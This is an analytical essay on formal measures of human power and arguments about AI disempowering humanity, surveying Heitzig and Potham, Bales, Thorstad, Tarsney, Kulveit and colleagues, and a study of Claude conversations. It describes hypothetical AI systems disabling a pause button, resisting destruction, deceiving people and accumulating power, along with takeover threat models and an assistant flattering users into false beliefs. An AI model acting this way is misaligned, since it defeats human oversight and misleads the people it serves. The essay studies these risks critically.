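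1. Capability for one goal, C. A goal is a set of situations the person would like to be in. C is 1 if the person is already in one of them and 0 if they cannot reach any. Otherwise it is a discount rate times the average C at the next step, which makes it the probability of reaching the goal, reduced for delay.
2. Individual power in bits: I = log₂ of the sum, over goals, of C^ζ.
3. Everyone's power at one moment: P = −log₂ of the sum, over people, of 2^(−ξI).
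4. Long-term power: L = −log₂ of the average, over possible futures, of [the discounted sum, over time, of 2^(−ηP)]^ρ.
5. The AI's policy: the probability of each action is proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the long-term power the action leads to, with a similar allowance for uncertainty.

Nora's field illustrates the second step. The table uses ζ = 2, leaves out delay and counts only the field's final states as goals.

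| Who or what decides | Sum of C² | Nora's power |
|---|---|---|
| Nora, between an orchard and a meadow | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 bit |
| An AI that carries out her choice of three outcomes | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1.58 bits |
| An AI that always digs a lake | 1 | 0 bits |
| A machine that picks one of three outcomes at random | 3 × 1/9 = 1/3 | −1.58 bits |

The averages used earlier would give Nora 1/2 in both of the last two rows. This measure gives her less with the random machine because raising C to a power above 1 gives more weight to outcomes she can rely on.

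The fifth step makes the AI favour better actions without always taking the best one. With β = 5, an action that leads to one more bit of long-term power than another is 2⁵ = 32 times as likely to be chosen. Heitzig and Potham chose this softer rule because their measure probably misses some aspects of power, and an AI that maximised it fully might sacrifice those.

### What the axioms settle

The 2026 version derives most of these formulas from axioms, which are conditions that a reasonable measure should meet. For individual power, the first four axioms require that all goals count equally, that more capability always means more power, that adding an unattainable goal changes nothing, and that a goal for which capability is the same in two situations does not affect their ranking. Together they imply that the measure must be a sum over goals of some function of C. The fifth axiom, reliability,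 requires that power rise when capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, so the function must curve upwards. The sixth requires that delaying every goal equally not change any ranking, which leaves only C^ζ with ζ above 1.

A final condition requires a person's power in unrelated areas of life to add up, which is why the measure uses a logarithm. Someone with 4 options in one area and 8 in an unrelated one has 32 combinations. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, the 4 options count as 2 bits, the 8 as 3 bits, and the 32 combinations as 5 bits, which is the sum of the two.

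| Step | What the axioms force | What remains a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | An increasing function based on an average over next states | Multiplying by a discount rate, as the simplest option |
| Individual power | A logarithm of a sum of C^ζ, with ζ above 1 | The value of ζ; the suggested value is 2 |
| Everyone's power now | The formula for P, with ξ above 0 | The value of ξ |
| Power over time | One of three forms | The form that penalises uneven power over time |
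| Power under uncertainty | One of three forms | The form that penalises uncertainty |
| Policy | Nothing | The softened rule and the value of β |

Combining individuals' power into a total for the whole population uses similar axioms and two more. Under the first, adding an all-powerful person leaves the total unchanged. The second has two alternative forms, which both lead to the same formula. Either the total must rise when power moves from a stronger person to a weaker one, or some losses to one person must be too large for any gain to an equally powerful person to offset.

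I find the reliability axiom the hardest to accept.

Suppose a person has a capability of 0.5 for each of two goals, so the squares add up to 0.5. If the AI raises one capability to 0.9 and lets the other fall to 0.1, the squares add up to 0.82 and the person counts as more powerful. But someone who actually had the second goal would be much worse off. The measure protects the weakest people, but among one person's goals it favours those that are already easy to attain.

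### How much inequality the measure allows

With ξ = 1, two people with 3 bits each have an aggregate power of −log₂(1/8 + 1/8) = 2. If one has 5 bits and the other 1, the aggregate is −log₂(1/32 + 1/2), or about 0.91.

| First person | Second person | Sum of bits | Aggregate P (ξ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 1 | 11 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.00 |

The weaker person's power largely determines the aggregate. Raising the stronger person's power from 5 bits to 10 adds less than a tenth of a bit to the aggregate, which can never exceed the weaker person's power. When changes are smaller, the measure lets one person's gain offset another's loss more easily. If someone with 20 options loses one, the AI can make up for it by giving two more options to another person with 20, or five more to a person with 40.

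The 2025 version requires ξ to be at least 1 and sets it to 1, while the 2026 version allows any value above 0. At ξ = 1, the measure gives limited protection to a person's last bit, the choice between two options. If two people have 1 bit each, no gain to one can make up for the other losing theirs. At ξ = 0.5, a gain that took one person above about 2.5 bits would make up for the other's loss.

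Even at ξ = 1, this protection depends on how many other people could gain. If three people have 1 bit each, the AI can take one person's last bit and still increase the aggregate by raising the other two above 2 bits each. If 1,000 others started with 1 bit each, ξ would have to be about 10 to rule this out no matter how much they gained. The protection is stronger when the others already have a lot of power, because further gains then add little to the aggregate. If they start with 10 bits each, no gain to 512 or fewer of them can make up for the loss of one person's last bit at ξ = 1.

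Adding people also lowers the formula's aggregate. One person with 3 bits gives an aggregate of 3, and adding a second person with 3 bits lowers it to 2. An AI that could influence how many people exist would therefore have a reason to prefer fewer, unless the modeller kept the population fixed. Heitzig and Potham expect large settings to raise problems of population ethics, as they do in theories of welfare. Similarly, each further moment adds a term that lowers long-term power, so a future that stopped could score better than one that continued. Their examples with a coma or a destroyed AI avoid this by making the final state repeat forever.

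### Helpful behaviour

In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham tested the objective in a grid world where a locked door separates one person from part of the grid. The AI treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the person's way. This is a useful check that the objective can lead an AI to help someone whose goal it does not know, but a test with only one person cannot show how the AI would divide power among several people. Otherwise, they rely on small mathematical models and informal arguments.

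One model concerns how many options to offer someone who sometimes chooses badly. An AI that maximised ordinary empowerment would offer as many as possible. An AI that maximised the paper's measure would stop at about (e^b − 1)/(ζ − 1), where b measures how reliably the person picks the option they want. With b = 3 and ζ = 2, that is 19 options. The person would pick the right one only 53% of the time from 19 options, compared with 83% from 5. The measure is 2.4 bits for 19 options and 1.8 bits for 5, so maximising it limits the menu but still allows many mistakes.

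The AI would also ask for confirmation. Suppose a person wants it to do one of two tasks, gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and discounts each step of delay by 1%. Their capability is 0.891 if the AI acts on the first order, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation and 0.958 if it asks for two, so it would ask once. It would also tend to commit itself in advance, as the gardener's robot could, and to follow social norms, such as driving on the usual side of the road.

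If two people need a resource and each extra unit adds no more bits of power than the one before, the AI would divide it equally. It might divide it unequally if larger amounts were disproportionately useful. Suppose each person's power in bits equals the square of the amount they receive. With 1 unit to share, an equal split gives each person ¼ bit, for an aggregate of −0.75, while giving everything to one person yields −0.58, so the AI would give it all to one person. With 2 units, an equal split gives each person 1 bit and is the better choice.

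### Protective, evasive and deceptive behaviour

Heitzig and Potham consider a person who can attain the equivalent of 100 goals and an AI that could give them a pill causing a permanent coma. The pill would give the person one more option, but taking it would remove nearly all the others. With a discount rate of 0.99, the AI would provide the pill only if it estimated the chance of the person taking it at less than about one in a million per step. Many people would approve of this caution, but the same reasoning could make the AI very protective about risks that people want to take.

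The AI would usually prevent people from destroying it, because they would permanently lose its help. It would let them pause it only if it expected them to do so rarely. In an example where a person can attain the equivalent of 100 goals with its help and 90 without, it disables the pause button if it expects the person to press it in more than about 1 in 11 steps. The measure counts the ability to pause the AI as roughly one more goal added to the hundred, and weighs it against the ten goals lost during a pause. This is a poor way to value a safeguard, since people who often want to pause an AI may well have a good reason.

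The AI might also deceive people about one another. In another example, two people each decide whether to cooperate. If both do, each reaches their goal with probability 3/4. If only one does, that person's probability is 1/3 and the other's is 1. If neither does, each has a probability of 1/6. If each correctly predicts the other's choice, one cooperates and the other doesn't. But if the AI convinces each that the other will refuse, both cooperate, and the aggregate rises from −3.3 to −1.8 bits (with ζ = 2 and ξ = 1). Heitzig and Potham suggest that the better outcome might justify the deception, but they also propose penalising the AI for inaccuracy in people's beliefs about one another.

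### The AI's own power

An AI that increases human power may gain even more power for itself. Heitzig and Potham imagine a series of boxes containing switches. Each switch controls a separate feature of the world, and in each box, fewer than half the switches have labels a human can read. The AI opens a box, hands over the readable switches and moves on to the next one. It keeps the others, because handing over switches the person can't use would only delay the next gain in human power. If each box holds 10 switches and 4 are readable, after three boxes the person controls 12 features and the AI controls 18.

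In this version the AI never uses its switches, but it would if the next box opened only after it had flipped them. In the 2026 version of their paper, Heitzig and Potham call it debatable whether such power-seeking is a problem when human power is also rising.

The objective has no term for the AI's own power, and it scores people's capabilities under the policy the AI is expected to follow. Nora has 1.58 bits with an obedient AI whether or not she could dismiss it, so the measure does not reflect the fall in her guaranteed value when she signs the field over. As a partial remedy, Heitzig and Potham suggest having the AI plan as if there were a small chance at each step that it would break down or start working against human power. This would give it a reason not to let people become too dependent on it.

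### People's power over one another

The measure could also limit an AI whose main job is something else. Heitzig and Potham suggest that an AI might assist its user as long as its actions are not expected to reduce humanity's aggregate power in the long run. This would give a hospital robot some reason to leave the patient's way clear, but the robot could still disempower one patient if enough others gained. A separate limit for each person would protect bystanders better, though it would also rule out many changes that help most people but slightly disempower a few.

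Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that they did not study how people can influence one another's capabilities and power. Suppose two neighbours have 3 bits each, and one owns the only bridge to town but always lets the other cross. Their aggregate power is 2, the same as if each owned a bridge, because the calculation uses the owner's expected behaviour rather than what the owner could do. An AI with this objective might therefore leave one neighbour dependent on the other's goodwill. The 2026 version mentions scoring groups as well as individuals as an option. This would include what the neighbours can achieve together, but still not what one could do to the other.

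## From greater AI power to human disempowerment

Many people who worry about powerful AI expect its gain to be humanity's loss. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. An AI's power-to increases.
2. The AI can then override people, or it takes something they need.
3. It uses this advantage against their interests.
4. The loss that follows is broad and lasting.

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives a longer version of the argument, which Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) condenses into six claims: (1) it will become possible to build powerful AI systems that plan and act; (2) people will have strong incentives to build them; (3) systems with the right goals will be much harder to build than systems with the wrong goals that still look attractive to use; (4) some of these misaligned systems will seek power over people; (5)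 the problem will grow until humanity is fully disempowered; and (6) this would be an existential catastrophe (a permanent loss of humanity's potential).

Bales thinks that writers on the subject have neglected the step from AI power to human disempowerment. The simplest argument for that step is that AI will gain power and one party's gain in power is always another's loss, so people will lose power. Bales replies that this argument uses "power" in two senses. One party's gain is always another's loss if power means domination, because nobody can dominate without dominating someone. But the reasons for expecting AI to gain power concern power-to, which several parties can gain at once. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and so gain power-to, and the patients she cures gain it too.

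### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

Bales distinguishes three kinds of human disempowerment. *Domination* is illegitimate power over people. *Incapacitation* is the loss of people's ability to build good lives, including their ability to find food and shelter and to form friendships. *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

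Like Pettit's doorkeeper, AI systems could dominate people without ever using their power. Bales thinks such domination would follow almost immediately if AI systems controlled armies and economies and did not care about people. He makes an exception for the case where some AI systems do care and build institutions to restrain the rest. He therefore focuses on whether AI systems would actively use illegitimate power.

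Disenfranchisement in Bales's sense concerns humanity as a whole, so it leaves out some severe political losses. If one person used obedient AI systems to become dictator of the world, almost everyone would lose their say, but humanity would not be disenfranchised, because a human would still be making the decisions.

People could also be disenfranchised while living well. Bales imagines humans keeping most of Earth while AI systems settle the rest of the Milky Way, either because the AI systems care a little about people or because people have weapons that make Earth not worth attacking. Nobody would lose anything they have today. Humans would lose out only compared with a future in which they shaped the galaxy themselves, and Bales leaves open whether to call this disempowerment.

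### Whether capable AI systems will gain power

The word "power" is also ambiguous in the premise that AI will gain it. Levinstein and Rushing (2023) distinguish three meanings in *Robustness and Resource Control*. An agent has *resource control power* if it controls things that matter to humanity, such as oxygen, money or other people's work. It has *goal-robust power* if it can still achieve its own goal when circumstances change. It has *goal-agnostic power* if an observer who doesn't know its goal would expect it to succeed, which is close to what POWER measures.

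Suppose two travellers are taking the bus to an airport, and only one has money for a taxi. That traveller can still get there if the bus breaks down, and so has more goal-robust power. Levinstein and Rushing argue that any AI with a distant goal will seek this kind of power, because it can't foresee everything that might happen. But people mainly have reason to fear an AI controlling resources, and whether an AI seeks that control depends on its goal and abilities. For example, a mathematician would cross the street for $10 million, but she might not give up years of mathematics to get rich.

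An AI that wanted to calculate digits of π might seize the world's chip factories. It might instead look after the economy that makes the chips, since a working economy can improve its designs and recover from damage. But an AI might well attack people if it saw them as a threat to its survival or needed large amounts of a material that they also need. Levinstein and Rushing estimate a 25% chance that an advanced AI will pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence. They do not derive this figure from their argument, so it is best read as a personal judgement.

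The π example also depends on who runs the economy, because a goal-robust AI has reason to protect human workers and firms only while it has nothing more reliable to replace them with.

Christian Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion mathematically in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. He represents an agent's power by the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each final outcome. If one situation offers every lottery that another does, plus others, an agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely to choose the first. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so they don't meet this condition.

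Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. An agent can either rule out one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely, or raise the probability of one outcome to 3/12, leaving 1/12 for each of the others. The table shows the agent's chance of getting an outcome it likes.

| Agent's goal | If it rules out one outcome | If it favours one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the single bad outcome | 1 | 11/12 |
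| Get the single good outcome | 1/9 | 1/4 |

An agent that is easy to please would rather rule out an outcome than make one more likely, while the reverse is true of an agent that is hard to please. Which option gives more power, in a sense that predicts behaviour, therefore depends on which kind of agent is more common.

This uncertainty disappears when one option is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever a goal-directed agent wants, it could not do better than absolute power, so many such agents would accept large sacrifices or risks to get it. Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. But if AI systems operate among many strong rivals, where seeking power is dangerous and rules out things like a quiet life, his results predict little about what they will do.

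The prediction is therefore strongest for an AI that is already close to being able to override everyone. This makes the first two premises hard to assess separately, because if no AI could come close to overriding people, there would also be less reason to expect one to try.

Thorstad objects that an agent may not pursue something even if it would help the agent achieve a goal. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument needs the much stronger claim that many kinds of intelligent agent would pursue something so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. He calls this claim *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* and finds no support for it in the theorems about power-seeking. For instance, the result about avoiding shutdown would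 help explain why people could not stop an AI that was already trying to disempower them, but it gives no reason to think that an AI would try.

### Overriding people or taking what they need

Bales gives two reasons why an AI might seek power over people. It could use that power to make them work for it, and to stop them from switching it off or building a rival. Both reasons apply only if the AI's abilities are in what he calls a Goldilocks zone. A weaker AI could not overpower people, and a much stronger one would not need their labour or be threatened by their resistance.

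If AI improves gradually, some systems should pass through this zone. But any AI able to overpower humanity might already be too capable to gain much from doing so. An AI might also disempower people while it passed through the zone and leave them alone afterwards. Bales notes that an AI could be strong in the abilities needed to seize power and weak in others. This seems to make the zone wider than it would appear on a single scale of ability. For example, an AI that planned better than any general might still need people to repair its power lines.

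An AI could also disempower people without controlling them, by taking resources. This route does not depend on the Goldilocks zone, since land is useful to an AI whether or not the landowners are. Gaining resources does not always deprive others. For example, someone who invents a better way of mining may leave everybody with more metal. But when the easily reached supply is limited, whatever one party takes leaves less for the rest.

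Thorstad discusses a model of this by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. It divides the universe into regions, and an AI adds up how much it values the state of each one. Suppose nothing that happens in one region could lower the AI's total by more than 10 points, while stripping that region's resources would let it gain 12 points elsewhere. Then leaving the region alone is never the AI's best plan.

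Thorstad replies that the AI's designers would choose how much weight it gives to the region where people live. If they made the weight large, the AI would move resources into that region instead of out of it. This is a fair answer to the theorem, but it protects people's resources more than their power. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also expect an AI to interfere heavily in any region it cares about, so an AI that gave people's region a large weight would give it ample resources but arrange it as the AI thought best.

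Several parties can have a great deal of power at once if they are willing to defer to one another. In Tarsney's example, friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any topping another suggested, so each has absolute power over the order. Their guaranteed value is much lower, because that measure does not assume the others will defer. Tarsney thinks power must be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and will not defer, and the negative correlations in Harris and Suo's gridworlds also suggest this. He leaves open when disempowering people becomes useful for most goals.

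### Using power against people's interests

Even an AI that wanted human labour and could take it by force might prefer to pay for it. Bales compares this with relations between countries, where war can leave even the winner worse off than trade would. People would probably use whatever AI systems they still controlled to retaliate against an AI that attacked them. If several powerful AI systems were competing, people might also form alliances with some of them. Trade would give both sides something to lose from a conflict.

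An AI that paid wages might still dominate its workers. Bales finds two tests in Allen's work for when power over someone is not domination. The first requires the holder to use the power for that person's benefit, while the second requires only that the person benefits. A self-interested employer could pass the second test and fail the first. Bales favours the first, so on his view trade makes incapacitation less likely but does not by itself rule out domination.

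Whether a powerful AI would disempower people depends heavily on the scope of its goals. A trading system's goal is narrow if it only has to advise on one stock within the next minute, and broad if it has to make as much money as possible, by any means and for all time. An AI with a sufficiently broad goal might work people as hard as it could, suppress even minor interference and take nearly every resource it could reach, which an AI with a narrow goal would rarely need to do. Bales makes an exception for large numbers of AI systems, which could together strip an area of resources even if each had modest needs, as locusts strip it of plants.

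In 2020 Turner proposed a more general link between power and harm, the *catastrophic convergence conjecture*, that if an AI's goals are not aligned with people's, the best way to pursue them will tend to be catastrophic for people because the AI would have an incentive to gain power. If this is right, preventing an AI from gaining power would prevent most catastrophes, even if its goals were wrong. That is a reason to penalise gains in power, as attainable utility preservation does. But the conjecture is unproven, as is the later, more specific conjecture about patient agents gathering resources at others' expense.

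Thorstad doubts that a preference for keeping options open would lead an AI to disempower people. He cites an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that removing people could remove options, because the AI would have fewer agents to interact with. An AI might also value its options, as people do, but not enough to cause a catastrophe.

Thorstad also objects to arguments that count possible goals. In Turner and colleagues' examples, shutdown is one state among many, so most reward functions favour something else. Thorstad replaces shutdown with Dreamland, a large network of states that an AI can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

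One could reply that a sophisticated AI would see all the states in Dreamland as much the same, but then we can learn little about shutdown from the number of states either. If most AI systems would instead choose Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. This seems a strong objection to predicting an AI's behaviour by counting states, though it has less force against someone who expects training to produce harmful goals for other reasons.

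Thorstad also points out that a decent person helps an old lady even though there are many more ways to mistreat her. He thinks anyone who predicts catastrophe has to argue that AI systems will badly lack moral understanding or motivation. Understanding looks like the smaller problem, since he cites evidence that existing systems already reproduce many human moral judgements. It is much harder to establish whether those judgements would guide an AI with a great deal to gain, and his bank example does not help, because it assumes someone who already cares about other people.

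### A broad and lasting loss

Bales closes with ten claims that matter to the argument. Four are about goals: some AI systems will be goal-driven, some of their goals will be broad, people will lack the control needed to make those goals safe, and seeking power will help achieve the goals. Three are about the AI systems' position: they will be much more capable than people at relevant tasks, they will outnumber people, and people will voluntarily hand them substantial power. The other three are that a Goldilocks zone exists, that force works better than cooperation, and that AI systems will seek power in situations where doing so disempowers others.

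Different kinds of disempowerment depend on different claims among the ten, so the argument does not require all of them. The table shows these dependencies for AI systems that seek power and do not care about people.

| Kind of disempowerment | What would make it more likely |
|---|---|
| Active domination | People's labour is useful to the AI or their resistance is dangerous, especially if force works better than trade |
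| Incapacitation | Broad goals or a great many AI systems, and either harsh control of people or the loss of resources they need to live well |
| Disenfranchisement | Broad goals, and enough power to control most of civilisation's resources or decisions |

Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment require extremely strong AI empowerment. The case for disempowerment is relatively strong if Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early proponents of the worry, are right to expect vastly capable AI with unbounded goals. In 2024, Bales thought the arguments for those assumptions were speculative. But some of his ten claims could be true while others are false. Growing AI capabilities could settle whether AI systems outperform people at the relevant tasks without settling whether their goals are broad or whether force would serve them better than trade.

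Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that handing decisions to AI does not in itself permanently disempower people. People may keep the right to make the decisions themselves, the ability to replace the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement. An argument that the loss of power is permanent has to explain how all of these would stop working. They also warn that evidence for one step towards catastrophe does not automatically support the others.

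### If people have AI systems of their own

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has given a reason to think people could keep most of their influence even if some AI systems sought power. His *strategy-stealing assumption* is that a group of people with AI systems that serve them could do as well as an unaligned AI with similar resources at gaining influence over the long-run future, using whatever strategies it could use. They would aim for flexible influence, which is useful for many goals, so they would not have to decide in advance how to use it.

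Suppose people control 99% of all resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. People could divide into 99 groups with 1% each, and every group could copy the AI's strategy. All 100 parties would then be in the same position, so each could expect 1% of the eventual influence, and people would keep 99%. They could do even better by working together to shut the unaligned AI down.

The argument fails if nobody knows how to build AI systems that serve people, because an unaligned AI would then have a cognitive advantage that people could not copy. It could also fail if people knew how to build such systems but neglected to use them. A reader of Christiano's post pointed to a tension between competing successfully in the long run and respecting the user's short-term preferences, including the wish to stay in control, since an AI that stops for approval may lose to one that doesn't.

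A lasting handicap for people could matter even if they start far ahead. If the unaligned AI's resources grew by 30% a year and people's by 10%, the AI's share of the total would rise from 1% to half in about 28 years. People also need food, clean air and a tolerable climate, which an AI could threaten while depending on them less.

The calculation also leaves out how people divide their 99%. If a few firms hold nearly all of it, humanity can keep its share of influence while most people have almost none.

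### How people could lose power without an AI seeking it

People can also lose power when no AI gains or seeks it. Suppose officials in the valley install a machine that picks the reservoir or the forest at random, and nobody can override it. The resident's score falls from 2/3 to 1/2, but no one has gained the choice she lost.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger loss that would not require any AI to plan a takeover. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on human participation. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also by supplying the labour and thought that keep them running. If AI supplies that labour and thought more cheaply, people will lose much of their influence.

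In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% for over a century. People can therefore direct the economy both as workers and as customers, and most of them earn the money they spend by working. A firm that kept human workers after AI became better and cheaper would tend to lose to firms that did not. Expecting this, people and firms might stop investing in human skills before AI had replaced the workers.

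Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people may grow richer while their share of economic influence shrinks, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment harms people mainly when they compete for something and the outcome depends on their share of influence. It could become absolute if AI systems bid up the price of land and energy, or if firms stopped making things for people who held so little of the total money.

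States also depend on their citizens. Suppose taxes on wages provide 80% of a government's revenue. A general strike would cost it most of its income, so it has a strong reason to listen to workers. If AI firms came to provide 95% of the revenue, the same strike would cost it little. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. Governments also need soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders that an automated force might carry out.

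In such a state, power might pass to a few officials, or to nobody in particular. The AI systems need not have broad goals or many options. A program that checks tax returns would have low POWER because it can do little else, but thousands of programs like it could still end a government's need for human staff.

Using one system to correct another can move the problem instead of solving it. If a state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people could keep buying what they wanted, but they would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. A state that protected people from harmful AI-made culture would gain more control over what they see and hear.

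Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could become effectively irreversible and might end in extinction. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it, and that making each AI follow its designers' intentions would not be enough. The economic and political mechanisms they describe are plausible, but their claim that human influence would collapse is less well supported. Norway, for example, remained a democracy after it became rich from oil, though it already had strong institutions and still taxes its citizens heavily. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they combine human disempowerment with uninterrupted progress in AI. If that progress depended on human institutions that were declining, the process might slow or stop.

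Kulveit and colleagues suggest detecting such changes by measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, and by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. A score for a single AI would not contain this information.

### Disempowerment in conversations with an assistant

People can also lose control in a more personal way. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations held with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

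They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince them that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into putting economic needs first, or write them a public comment that misstates their view.

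This definition concerns what happens to people rather than what they are able to do. Someone who submits the misleading comment could still have written their own, so a measure of their options might show no loss. A prisoner who understands their situation and acts on their values would count as situationally empowered. Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their values, so someone who has a satellite navigator is not disempowered by losing the ability to navigate by the stars.

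A transcript rarely reveals a person's values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one rated this potential in the rest from none to severe. The second model also looked for signs that disempowerment had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the assistant had written.

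| What the assistant might distort | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

These rates are low, but 0.076% of 100 million conversations a day would be 76,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Where users' beliefs were at risk, the assistant usually flattered them by confirming what they already thought, and rarely invented something new. Some users came to believe in elaborate conspiracies and ended relationships because of them. Others sent messages the assistant had drafted and soon regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

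Sharma and colleagues think the figures for actual disempowerment are probably too low, because users may never notice the problem or may not return to mention it. Errors by the rating model could also make the figures too high. In tests, its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the measured rates are so low that wrongly flagging one harmless conversation in 10,000 would account for more than half of the figure for actions. The study also covers only one assistant and treats each conversation separately, so it could not follow what people did afterwards.

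In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not identify the cause. More vulnerable people may have started giving ratings, for example, or users may have become more willing to confide in the assistant.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They also did so when they appeared to have adopted a false belief, but not when the assistant had led them into actions or judgements that went against their values. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply, but these ratings suggest that flattery may often not reduce approval. This matters because, in Oberman's model of reliance on advice, the adviser's incentive to be helpful depends on flattery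 reducing its approval.
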